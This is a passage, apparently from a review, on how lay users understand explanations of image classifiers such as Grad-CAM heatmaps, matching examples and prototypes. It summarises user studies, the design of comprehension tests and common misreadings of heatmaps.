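> The program gave this photo a score for each of 1,000 labels, and "boxer" got the highest. The colours show roughly which parts of the photo raised the score for "boxer". Red parts raised it most and blue parts least, and some blue parts may have lowered it. The colours do not show why a part mattered, such as whether it was because of its shape or its colour. A clear red patch can appear even when the label is wrong.

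Each sentence replaces a common phrase that promises too much:

| Sentence | Common phrase | Problem with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| First | "The AI recognised a boxer." | It treats the answer as correct. The program had to pick one of its labels, even if none applied. |
| Second | "Red shows where the AI looked." | The network processes every pixel. It has no gaze that rests on one place and misses another. |
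| Third | "The red parts were the important ones." | Parts that lowered the score mattered too, and covering the reddest part may not change the label. |
| Fourth | "The AI ignored the blue parts." | Blue can hide evidence against the class, or a contribution only slightly smaller than the others. |
| Fifth | "The AI knew it by its face." | Red on the face does not reveal whether the network responded to the muzzle, the fur or something else. |
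| Sixth | "See why you can trust this answer." | Grad-CAM produces a heatmap for any class, whether or not the label is right. |

In the Merlin caption, the model "considers" the red regions as evidence. This wording is better than "looked" because evidence is at least related to the score, but "considers" suggests that the network weighed the regions one by one, as a person might.

### Introducing matching examples

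For a search within the predicted class, the introduction could read:

> These three photos come from the collection that developers used to train the program. Of the photos labelled "boxer" in that collection, these are the most like yours by the program's measurements. The program did not compare your photo with them to choose its answer. They may resemble your photo in something other than the dog, such as the background. We searched only photos labelled "boxer", so the labels would match the program's answer even if it were wrong.

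The first sentence avoids "photos the AI remembers" because the network stores weights rather than photos. The second replaces "photos that look the same to the AI" because nearest neighbours can still be far apart, and their ranking depends on the chosen distance measure. The third rules out "The AI chose 'boxer' because your photo looks like these", which reverses the order of events. One Merlin user with a background in AI raised this problem, saying that examples felt like "cheating interpretability" unless the app really grouped similar photos to identify birds.

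The fourth sentence replaces "Notice the similar face and ears" because the search has not determined what makes the photos alike. The last sentence replaces "Similar photos confirm the answer". If the search covers all classes, the designer has to rewrite the second and last sentences. Text that is true and simple can still confuse people, so it needs testing like the rest of the display.

### Practice with feedback

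Lay users may need examples or practice as well as a written introduction. *HIVE* also showed participants a preview of the task with one correct and one incorrect prediction. For ProtoTree, a network that identifies birds by following a decision tree, it first taught participants to use a simple decision tree for fruit. After each of two exercises, they saw the right answer and the reason for it. Participants scored 86.5% on these exercises, so *HIVE* concluded that their low accuracy on the birds was not due to unfamiliarity with decision trees.

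Feedback also corrects people's opinion of their own understanding. Across the studies, participants rated their understanding 3.7 on average after the introduction and 3.8 after the task, where 3 meant "fair" and 4 meant "good". After seeing their scores, they lowered the rating to 3.5. The largest drop, from 3.9 to 3.0, was in a group that had judged ImageNet predictions from Grad-CAM heatmaps.

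Practice should include both right and wrong predictions, as well as cases where the explanation is unhelpful. Zhao and colleagues required participants to pass four unambiguous trials before the study. Such trials can screen out people who have misunderstood the instructions, but they do little to prepare the rest for hard cases. A useful exercise for heatmaps is to ask people whether the label will change if a patch covers the red area, then run the network on the covered image and show them the result.

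### What lay people say they want

Jeyakumar and colleagues compared six explanation methods on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for online tasks. They collected 4,970 valid responses from 455 people, in separate studies of images, text, audio and heart recordings. In the image study, participants saw a small photograph, the label a convolutional network had given it, and two explanations, and chose the better explanation. The network used only ten classes, such as "ship" and "airplane". The matching examples were the training images with the highest cosine similarity to the photograph in the last convolutional layer.

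| Method | Chosen when available |
|---|---|
| Matching examples | 89.6% |
| Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM | 50.8% |
| LIME | 47.7% |
| Saliency maps, made from the gradient for each pixel | 39.4% |
| Anchor, which shows regions that are enough for the label | 38.9% |
| SHAP | 33.7% |

People also preferred examples for audio and heart recordings, but for text they preferred LIME, which highlights words. The researchers caution that the results show which methods appeal to people without knowledge of machine learning, and do not show that any method is inherently superior.

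The Merlin users preferred a different kind of explanation. Kim and colleagues interviewed each of the 20 users for about an hour in July and August 2022. They showed each user three real identifications: a correct one, a mistake that a person might make, and one that a person would not. Each came with four mock-up explanations: a heatmap, examples, a list of concepts, such as "long beak", with numerical weights, and a set of prototypes, which linked boxed parts of the photograph to similar parts of other birds.

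Fourteen users named prototypes as their favourite. They liked that prototypes were visual and resembled the way birders teach each other, though some found the boxes cluttered and one said that few species differ in their feet. Concepts were popular for similar reasons, but the numbers overwhelmed some users, and one asked whether 1.7 was good.

Users disagreed most about heatmaps. Some found them intuitive, while ten complained that they were too coarse or uninformative, often because they just highlighted the bird. Everyone found examples easy to understand, but eight thought they conveyed little because they did not show which features the app had used. The researchers would combine prototypes with short concept names that appear when the user taps a box, and make the numbers optional.

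The two studies used different images and offered different choices, since Jeyakumar and colleagues did not include prototypes. A photograph of another ship may seem a good reason for the label "ship", but a photograph of another wren is less help to someone trying to tell two wrens apart. Preferences in one setting are therefore a poor guide to preferences in another. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), participants rated heatmaps as less understandable than no explanation (2.73 versus 3.24), while plain boxes around the relevant area scored 3.67.

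Preference is also weak evidence of comprehension because people can dislike an explanation for being accurate. Jeyakumar and colleagues observed that a heatmap might highlight the sky around an airplane because the network relied on the sky, whereas a person would rather see the airplane highlighted. The heatmap that person rejects may show the most useful thing to know about the classifier. People can also find an explanation convincing when the classifier is wrong. One Merlin user worried that this would be "detrimental" to people learning about birds, who might believe the explanation and remember the wrong species.

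## Testing whether people have understood

People can like an explanation without learning anything from it, so researchers test comprehension with tasks that have a right answer. These tasks require different things, and people can pass some of them without knowing anything about the classifier.

### The main tasks

| Task | What participants do | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Predict the classifier's label for a photograph | 50% with two labels |
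| Accepting or rejecting | Judge whether one prediction is right | 50% |
| Picking the right prediction | Choose the correct one of several predictions | 25% with four |
| Choosing a classifier | Identify the most accurate network | 50% with two, 33% with three |
| Finding a planted bias | Name the feature the classifier relies on | Depends on the number of options |
| Self-rating | Rate their own understanding | None |

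In forward simulation, a participant's answer is correct if it matches the classifier's output, even if the classifier was wrong. Some researchers show the explanation during the test, while others show it only in a training phase, so that participants have to apply what they learned to new photographs.

When the task is to accept or reject a prediction, the right answer depends on what the photograph shows, so an experienced birdwatcher can do well without looking at the explanation. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, call this the agreement task and use it mainly to measure confirmation bias. In their main test, participants see four predictions for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and pick the correct one. Comparing four explanations makes it harder to accept the first plausible one. For some explanations, participants also choose which of the four classes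 the network predicted. This is a form of forward simulation, and guessing would be right 25% of the time.

Asking people to choose between classifiers, as Zhang and colleagues did, tests whether explanations show them how good each classifier is overall. A single choice is weak evidence of what one person has understood, so such results describe groups.

Researchers can plant a bias by training a classifier to rely on a chosen feature, then ask people what it relies on. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* reported a test of this kind in 2022, with 240 participants and computer-generated images. People who saw only images and the model's predictions did better than those who saw concept-based explanations, which explain predictions by visual patterns that recur across many images. They did about as well as people who saw counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would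 have to change for the prediction to change, although counterfactual explanations helped with some features.

Self-ratings have no right answer. For *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with computer vision experience used five-point scales to rate whether each heatmap gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

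### Recognising the object is a different task

Some studies test only whether people can recognise what a heatmap highlights. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2024) explained the predictions of a ResNet-152 scene classifier with Grad-CAM and XRAI, a method that scores whole segments of a picture. They blacked out all but the 5% of each photograph that the method ranked highest. For comparison, they made fragments from the places where other people had looked and from areas that people had outlined as important.

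Participants read a label such as "windmill" for one second, saw a fragment of an image, and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. Someone guessing would be wrong half the time. In the harder version, with 24 participants, every wrong label came from a similar class, so "windmill" might be followed by a fragment of a lighthouse. The table shows the error rates.

| Source of the fragment | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
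|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% |
| Eye movements | 4.0% | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Outlined areas | 4.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% |

Grad-CAM often uncovered the bottom of a lighthouse and left the top hidden, but in dining rooms it tended to uncover the dishes on the table. These error rates measure how recognisable a fragment is to a person. People could recognise a dining room from a dish on a table, but when the researchers gave the same fragments to the network, it did not rank the right class among its top five for any of the indoor scenes. Müller and colleagues also point out that they cannot tell from their experiments whether heatmaps are useful, because the comparison without an explanation would have been the whole photograph, which is easier to recognise than a twentieth of it.

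Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) introduced MorphoSHAP, a method that divides a picture into shapes and estimates how much each shape contributed to the score. They tested it with a similar task, which they called "forward simulation". They showed 43 people a heatmap beside a masked ImageNet photograph and asked, "What is this object?" Participants chose from four classes or answered "Not sure". They were right 91.7% of the time with Grad-CAM and 89.7% with MorphoSHAP. But when they saw all the heatmaps for a photograph side by side, they picked MorphoSHAP as the best explanation in 60.1% of trials and Grad-CAM in 15.2%.

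The difference between this task and real forward simulation shows when the classifier makes a mistake. If a network labels a photograph of a zebra "fence", the right answer in forward simulation is "fence", but the right answer to "What is this object?" is "zebra". A neat cut-out of the zebra would help people name the object but mislead them about the network's label.

*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a test more closely tied to the classifier. Two hundred participants saw heatmaps for photographs that contained at least two kinds of object and chose which of two the model was focusing on. They learned the answer only after responding. Both objects were visible, so participants had to use the heatmap and could not succeed just by recognising an object. However, they did not have to know what label the model would give or why.

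### Scoring right and wrong predictions separately

Someone who doesn't understand the classifier at all can get nearly the same total score on a forward simulation test as someone who partly understands it. Suppose the test has 30 photographs of huskies and wolves, and the classifier labels 20 of them correctly. Ann knows nothing about how the classifier works, but she knows the animals well and always predicts the correct species. She matches the classifier on those 20 photographs and scores 67%. Ben has noticed that the classifier tends to answer "wolf" when there is snow. He matches 15 of its 20 correct answers and 6 of its 10 mistakes, and scores 70%.

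| Participant | Classifier right (20) | Classifier wrong (10) | Total | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 100% | 0% | 67% | 50% |
| Ben | 75% | 60% | 70% | 67.5% |
| Someone who tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The separate rates show that Ann anticipated none of the mistakes and Ben anticipated more than half, even though their totals are almost equal.

The average in the last column is useful because it does not reward Ann's strategy. Suppose someone predicts the correct species with probability $q$, whether or not the classifier is right. With two labels, they match a fraction $q$ of its correct answers and $1-q$ of its mistakes, so their average is

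$$\frac{q + (1-q)}{2} = 50\%.$$

The same reasoning applies when users accept or reject predictions. Someone who accepts all 30 labels scores 67% overall, with 100% on the correct labels and 0% on the incorrect ones.

Ann's strategy is an extreme case of belief projection, which Yang and colleagues measured with a ResNet-50. The strategy is especially tempting with everyday photographs because people usually know the correct answer and the classifier usually gives it.

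In real studies, results also depend on whether the AI's prediction was right. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 studies of heatmaps from 52 publications. Heatmaps usually helped with tasks about the AI, such as predicting its answer, only when the AI was wrong, whereas they usually helped with tasks about the image, such as naming the bird in it, only when the AI was right. Averaging over trials with right and wrong predictions can therefore hide a benefit or make it look more general than it is.

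Separate scores require enough cases that the classifier got wrong. With only ten, someone tossing a coin would get at least six right 38% of the time, so Ben's 60% could easily be luck. A single participant would need to get nine right before guessing became an unlikely explanation. Researchers can combine the results of many participants or include more of the classifier's mistakes. If half of the classifier's answers are wrong, Ann's total falls to 50%, but participants may also conclude that the classifier is much worse than it is.

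### Controls

Even a good score on the classifier's mistakes does not prove that the explanation helped. Participants might have guessed that the classifier would fail on blurred photographs, or worked out how it behaves from the labels alone. The basic control is a group that sees the same photographs and labels without explanations. In Müller's review, 47 of the 68 studies had such a group. Of these, 55% found that heatmaps helped in at least one condition, 30% found that they made things worse and 70% found no effect. The percentages overlap because a study can have several results.

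One group should take the test with explanations and a different group without them. If the same people take it first without heatmaps and then with them, they may improve simply through practice.

A second control is a heatmap that contains no information about the classifier. It could be random or mark the parts of a picture that stand out to the eye. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) used the second kind, because any coloured overlay might make people look more carefully. If the real heatmaps do no better than the control heatmaps, their content has not helped.

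Hiding the class names prevents people from answering from their own knowledge. If four heatmaps for a photograph of a boxer are labelled "boxer", "sofa", "toaster" and "airliner", people can pick the right one without using the heatmaps. Kim and colleagues therefore left out the names in their main *HIVE* tests. A group without explanations would then have had no basis for choosing, so they compared the results with chance. However, a real application does show the label, so the test is less like normal use.

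An explanation shown during a forward simulation test can also reveal the answer. If a method coloured every photograph blue when the classifier predicted "husky" and red when it predicted "wolf", people could score 100% without learning why the classifier chose either label. Colin and colleagues prevented this by removing the heatmaps during the test. They let participants look back at the training examples so that the results would depend less on memory.

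Most online studies also need to filter out people who click at random. In *Disentangling Hallucinations*, one of the 31 heatmaps was an easy attention check. Other researchers ask comprehension questions beforehand and exclude anyone who fails twice. This improves the data but may remove the people who find explanations hardest to understand, so the results could overstate how well lay users in general understand them.

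### Whether more faithful explanations are better understood

Colin and colleagues tested whether a faithful explanation is enough for people to understand a classifier, using 1,150 online workers and six heatmap methods. If it were, developers could choose an explanation by computer and skip the user study. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's labels and then predicted its answers for seven new ones. While studying, each group saw one kind of heatmap or none.

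The tests used three pairs of classes. An InceptionV1 network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Another classifier sorted leaves from two plant families that people could not tell apart by shape. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified kit foxes and red foxes, which it often confused. For the two animal pairs, half of the answers shown were wrong, so prior knowledge alone did not help.

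The researchers divided each group's accuracy by the accuracy of the group without explanations. In the last husky and wolf session, for example, people who had trained with Grad-CAM were right 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those without heatmaps, a ratio of 1.34. The table gives the ratios over all three sessions.

| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
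| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradients times pixel values | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map made without the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the photograph. For huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no explanation. For leaves, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and plain gradients were significantly better. No method helped with the foxes.

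Deletion scores did not predict these results. Some of the best-scoring methods were among the least useful to people, and the scores did not explain why every method failed on the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps help when knowing where the evidence lies is enough. People can work out the wolf classifier's trick from a red patch on the snow, but they cannot tell from a red patch on a fox's ear which property of the ear separates the two species. In support of this, the researchers found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This is a correlation over only three pairs of classes, and the researchers chose the foxes because the network confused them so often. The result does not mean that Grad-CAM never helps people understand a ResNet-50.

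In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared ratings, tasks and automatic scores in a single study of a ResNet-50. Their 166 participants had degrees in information or communication technology, so they were not typical lay users, though about half had no experience with heatmaps. Each person saw heatmaps from Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, they looked at three photographs with heatmaps and estimated how often the network classified that class correctly. They then judged which of six more photographs it would get right.

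| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong judgements about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Trust in the classifier (1–5) | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (1–5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |

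Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. Grad-CAM led to significantly better accuracy estimates than both other methods, and to better judgements about single photographs than LIME. Even the automatic tests of faithfulness give conflicting results for Guided Backpropagation. It had the best value on four of the seven automatic measures, including deletion, but its heatmaps were among those that barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights.

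The study had no comparison group without heatmaps, so it can rank the three methods but cannot show that any of them helped. The error rates give reason to doubt that they did. If the selected photographs were typical of ImageNet, where the standard ResNet-50 is about 76% accurate, someone who marked every prediction "correct" would have been wrong only about 24% of the time, compared with 37% for participants who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps.

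Both studies compared methods that differ in appearance as well as faithfulness. Grad-CAM produces smooth patches, while Guided Backpropagation produces thin outlines, and people may find one easier to read than the other. To isolate the effect of faithfulness, Baer and colleagues kept the look of the heatmap the same and changed only how accurately it was placed.

The researchers used time series, shown as curves on a chart, instead of photographs. People can often recognise what is in a photograph, so their own knowledge makes up for a poor heatmap. With an unfamiliar curve, they had to rely on the heatmap. The researchers also simulated the AI, because nobody knows the correct heatmap for a real network. Each curve rose and fell at random, with one peak added for class A or one valley for class B. The heatmap marked where the peak or valley was, but participants had to work out for themselves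 that its shape decided the class.

The researchers divided the 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, into four groups. In one group, the highlighted area covered the feature completely. In the others, the researchers shifted it to cover 85%, 70% or 55% of the feature. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

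| Overlap with the feature | Average accuracy | People who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, since the data fit both no loss and a loss of almost 15 percentage points. Accuracy did not differ meaningfully between 70% and 55%, probably because hardly anyone was still learning anything from the heatmap.

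The averages do not show that scores were split among the 51 people who saw fully correct heatmaps. Twenty-three of them predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly, while many of the others stayed near 50%. Nobody who saw heatmaps with 70% or 55% overlap scored above 75%. Inaccurate heatmaps can thus prevent people from understanding the AI, and even accurate ones do not ensure understanding. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across all four groups described only the coloured regions and did not mention the curve underneath.

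These figures do not translate directly into a pass mark for Grad-CAM, because an overlap of 85% on a curve is not equivalent to any particular deletion score on a photograph, and real heatmaps can be wrong in ways other than being shifted. The experiment also had no group without heatmaps, so it is unclear whether the worst ones misled people or just did not help them. The experiment adds to the two comparisons of methods by providing evidence that large errors in a heatmap harm comprehension, even though small differences in automatic scores are a poor guide to it.

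Predicting the AI and explaining it were also partly separate abilities. Of the 23 people who predicted the AI well with fully correct heatmaps, 12 named the right rule, 9 named a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern. Some may have learned to recognise the shapes without being able to describe them, so it is safer to test both abilities. Asking people whether they understood was less informative. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 55% overlap, 37% still agreed, although their group did little better than chance.

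## How lay people misread heatmaps

A Grad-CAM heatmap for ResNet-50 shows roughly which regions of a photograph raised the score of one class. Lay people often read more into it. The table lists five misreadings, each with a question that designers can ask users to check for it.

| Misreading | Test question | Answer that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| The colours record something physical, such as warmth. | "Apart from the photo and the classifier, what did the software need to make these colours?" | "A heat sensor." |
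| Knowing where the evidence is means knowing why. | "The dog's face is red. Did the program respond to its shape, its colour or something else?" | Any one of these |
| A heatmap that covers the object proves the label. | "The red area covers the bird. Is the species name right?" | "Yes, it found the bird." |
| One heatmap gives a rule for all photographs. | "The snow behind this wolf is red. Does the program always rely on snow?" | "Yes." |
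| Strong colour means high confidence. | "Both heatmaps have a deep red patch. How sure was the program of each label?" | "Very sure of both." |

The right answer in the last four rows is "The heatmap does not show this." A test should also include questions that people can answer from the heatmap, or they will learn to give the same reply every time.

### What people ask about heatmaps

Designers cannot easily guess what will confuse people. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, 60 of the 120 participants discussed a Grad-CAM or LIME picture with what they believed was a chatbot, but a machine learning expert typed the replies. The researchers often failed to anticipate the participants' 397 questions, which they sorted into six categories.

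| Category | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Basic concepts of explanation methods | 95 | What is the explanation model used for? |
| How explanation methods work | 91 | Why does LIME not highlight the whole leopard? |
| Basic concepts in machine learning | 85 | What is a deep learning model? |
| Uses, performance and limits of machine learning | 68 | How precise is the classifier? |
| Other explanations | 42 | What if a picture shows both fish and humans? |
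| Reading the picture | 16 | What do red and blue mean? |

Only 4% of the questions were about reading the picture. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the pictures were fairly easy to understand, but people ask what a colour means only if they realise that they don't know. The screen also described the explanation in words, which may have answered some questions in advance. Nearly half were about the explanation methods. One participant raised the problem of faithfulness by asking how anyone could be sure that the classifier and the explanation followed the same logic.

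### Taking the colours literally

Several of these participants thought that a Grad-CAM heatmap showed real heat. They believed that the classifier recognised animals by their warmth, and asked how it could measure this from a picture or why lifeless objects were warmer than their surroundings. One asked, "So a heat sensor is not required?" Red actually stands for a large contribution to a class score, and a designer could use green instead. The name "heatmap" probably encourages the mistake, so it might be better to call it a coloured overlay in displays for lay users.

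Others mistook the explanation method for the classifier. One participant asked whether the model used the explanation method to classify the image, and another asked whether the Swin transformer used LIME. People who believe this may expect a better heatmap to produce better labels, but the heatmap software does not affect the labels.

Zhang and colleagues quote four people on heat and two on the confusion with the classifier, but did not count how many people held each belief. All the participants were students or staff at a university in Singapore, so the misreadings could be more or less common among other people.

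Heatmap colours can also influence people when the colours are unrelated to the classifier. In the experiment by Colin and colleagues, one group trained with heatmaps that highlighted whatever stood out to the eye. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis that covers the same experiment, reports that these maps made people worse at predicting the classifier's answers, and suggests that a wrong explanation is worse than none. But the effect was small and did not appear for the leaves.

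### Taking "where" for "why"

A heatmap shows only location, but someone who sees red on a dog's face may conclude that the network recognised the dog by the shape of its muzzle. Whether a feature explains a label also depends on which other label it is compared with. Elisha and colleagues point out that fur texture may separate a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why the label was "dog" and not "cat".

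In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested whether people could use heatmaps to work out what a network responds to and predict its output. They adapted a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet to PASCAL VOC and made the heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces outlines more finely than Grad-CAM.

The 64 participants predicted whether the network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each prediction, they could study 12 similar training photographs with the network's results, half of which were correct. Half the participants also saw heatmaps for these 12 photographs, but nobody saw a heatmap for the photograph whose result they had to predict. Before each prediction, participants listed two or three features they thought the network was sensitive to. The researchers separated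 features that a heatmap could highlight, such as ears or legs, from general ones such as the background, colour or image quality.

| | With heatmaps | Without heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 60.7% | 55.1% |
| Share of named features that a heatmap could highlight | 83.9% | 54.6% |

The heatmaps affected what people noticed. For horses, people shown heatmaps mentioned legs, tail, belly and outline more often, and colour and background less often. The researchers did not check whether the network relied on the features people named, so this does not show that people had learned what it used. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that heatmaps may distract people from contrast and lighting, which affect the whole picture and so cannot be marked in one place.

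The improvement in predictions was less than one photograph out of 14 and only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). It also looks small compared with the result of always answering "yes", which would have been right 71% of the time. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, including four that did not contain it.

Participants expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%. Across both groups, they predicted 79.4% of its correct detections, 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses. This looks like belief projection, and the heatmaps did little to correct it. All participants had a technical background, and there is no obvious reason to expect people without one to do better.

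In *Understanding the Role of Explanations in Computer Vision Applications*, Alqaraawi (2022) asked 144 people which part of a cat or horse would lower the network's score most if covered. Each person saw the photograph beside one of six kinds of map, including Grad-CAM and the output of an edge detector.

Only one kind of map led to better answers than the edge detector, which draws outlines without using the network. Alqaraawi had made it by hiding each body part in turn and recording the change in the score, so it nearly showed the answer. People who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps did no better than those who saw the outlines. People therefore could not tell from the colours how much each part mattered, even when the questions were about where the evidence lies.

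### Taking a well-placed heatmap as proof

A heatmap for the wrong species often covers the bird, because similar species share most of the features that raise their scores. Lay users may mistake this coverage for confirmation that the network has identified the species correctly. The heatmap is computed from the network's score, so it contains no independent information about the true species.

In *HIVE*, Kim and colleagues tested whether people can tell correct predictions from incorrect ones when they see an explanation. They ran 19 studies in 2022, each with 50 online workers, who on average rated their knowledge of machine learning between having heard of it and knowing the basics. Two of the four methods tested, Grad-CAM and BagNet, produce heatmaps. The researchers applied Grad-CAM to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and to a convolutional network they trained on birds. BagNet is a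 network that adds up evidence from small patches of the image, so its heatmap is part of how it reaches its prediction.

In the agreement task, workers rated their confidence in one prediction after seeing its heatmap. In the main task, they compared heatmaps for four classes and chose both the correct class and the one they thought the network had predicted. The four classes were the network's top four, or its top three plus the true class if its prediction was wrong. The display omitted the class names.

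| | Grad-CAM, birds | Grad-CAM, ImageNet | BagNet, birds | BagNet, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct prediction | 72.4% | 70.8% | 75.6% | 66.0% |
| Accepted a wrong prediction | 67.2% | 55.2% | 57.6% | 64.4% |
| Chose the correct class, network right | 71.2% | 51.2% | 45.6% | 38.4% |
| Chose the correct class, network wrong | 26.4% | 30.0% | 32.0% | 26.0% |
| Identified the prediction, network right | 69.2% | 48.0% | 50.4% | 46.8% |
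| Identified the prediction, network wrong | 53.6% | 35.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |

Guessing would give 50% in the first two rows and 25% in the others. With Grad-CAM on birds, workers accepted wrong predictions nearly as often as correct ones. Their success rates on correct and wrong predictions averaged 52.6%, little better than guessing. The average on ImageNet was 57.8%.

Kim and colleagues interpret the first two rows as confirmation bias, since people who saw an explanation tended to believe the prediction even when it was wrong. To establish that the heatmaps caused this, they would have needed a group that judged the same predictions without heatmaps. But that group would have had no basis for judging them, because the class names were hidden.

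Other causes are therefore possible. Workers may have assumed that a classifier is usually right, or leaned towards agreeing when unsure. On ImageNet, they accepted 55.2% of wrong predictions, which is not statistically distinguishable from 50% given how much individual workers differed. Heatmaps did not protect people from wrong labels in this study, but people might have accepted just as many without them.

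The results of the main task also suggest a simpler explanation than bias. When the network was wrong, workers did no better than chance at finding the correct class, even with four Grad-CAM heatmaps to compare. On birds, they identified the class the network had predicted in 53.6% of these cases, so they could infer something about its scores from the heatmaps. But they could not tell that the highest score belonged to the wrong species, and an unbiased reader would have had the same difficulty.

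When the network was right, the correct class was also the class it predicted, and workers scored almost equally on the two questions (71.2% and 69.2%). They may therefore have chosen the correct class largely by identifying the network's prediction.

There is even less evidence that workers accepted labels because the heatmap covered the object. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between workers' confidence in a prediction and how well the Grad-CAM heatmap matched the object's location. In another version of the ImageNet task, they told workers the true class. Accuracy at choosing the correct heatmap fell from 51.2% to 49.2% when the network was right, and from 30.0% to 27.2% when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that knowing the class name may have led workers to prefer heatmaps that fitted the object, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

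Workers still valued explanations. On average across all the methods, they would prefer a network without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk task such as identifying birds, or 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk task such as autonomous driving.

Some people mistakenly blame the heatmap when it misses the object. In Alqaraawi's pilot study of 20 people, two stopped relying on the heatmaps after seeing them highlight things outside the object. One complained that a heatmap "can identify things that are not relevant". If the heatmap was faithful, the network had relied on irrelevant things, and the participant had dismissed a useful warning.

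Checking whether heatmaps cover the object can still help people choose between networks. Before talking with the expert, participants in Zhang and colleagues' study picked the most accurate of three networks 81% to 82% of the time from Grad-CAM heatmaps. With LIME they did so only 37% to 38% of the time, and guessing would give 33%. All three networks gave the same labels, so participants must have used the heatmaps to tell them apart.

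However, the researchers had deliberately chosen photographs for which the better networks had more sensible heatmaps. For a Siamese cat, for example, the best network's heatmap covered the head and body, while a weaker one's also covered the background. Someone who thought the colours showed body heat could also have picked the best network's heatmap, because the cat looked warmest in it. Participants rated their own understanding at only about 4 out of 7. The result shows that people can recognise a better network when its heatmaps look better, but before relying on this, a designer would have to check that the better of the networks in question do have better-looking heatmaps.

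### Taking one heatmap as a rule

A heatmap explains one class score for one photograph. Someone who sees red on the snow behind a wolf may conclude that the network always relies on snow, or may take a sensible heatmap of a horse as evidence that it never relies on a watermark. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) cites studies in which non-experts generalised from explanations of single predictions to the whole model. It argues that users are not solely to blame, because explanations can omit what people need to interpret them correctly. *FaceX* (2024) notes that heatmaps such as Grad-CAM's can point to biased decisions in particular examples, but that looking at single examples makes it difficult to assess a model's overall behaviour.

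Someone who looks at only a few heatmaps can easily miss a problem with the classifier. About 20% of the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC's training set carried a watermark. Suppose a network relies on the watermark whenever it is there, and the heatmap always shows this. The probability that none of five randomly chosen horse photographs has a watermark is $0.8^5$, or 33%. Someone would have to look at 14 heatmaps to bring the risk of missing the problem below 5%. They would need more than 14 if the network used the watermark only sometimes or the heatmaps were less faithful.

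Seeing many heatmaps is not always enough either. In *Do explanations expose bias?*, Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025) trained a fair face-recognition network on a balanced set of synthetic faces. They also trained two biased networks, one on data in which dark-skinned faces appeared only from the front, and the other on data in which light-skinned faces did. Forty participants each completed 32 trials comparing heatmaps from these networks, made with layer-wise relevance propagation.

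| Fair network compared with | Chose the fair network | Chose the biased network | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that saw dark-skinned faces only from the front | 52.8% | 47.2% | 0.36 |
| Network that saw light-skinned faces only from the front | 41.9% | 58.1% | 0.005 |

Participants did not reliably pick the fair network in either comparison, and in the second they chose the biased one significantly more often. Their confidence did not consistently follow the fairness of the networks. The p-values come from a binomial test, which treats all choices as independent. Each person made several choices, so the evidence that people preferred the biased network is weaker than the p-value of 0.005 implies. The finding that participants failed to recognise the fair network does not depend on the independence assumption.

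Bias from gaps in the training data is hard to see in a heatmap because it isn't located in any one part of the picture. A heatmap of one face can show that the eyes and nose mattered, but not that the training data had no similar faces viewed from the side. To find that out, developers would have to compare the network's accuracy across combinations of skin tone and pose.

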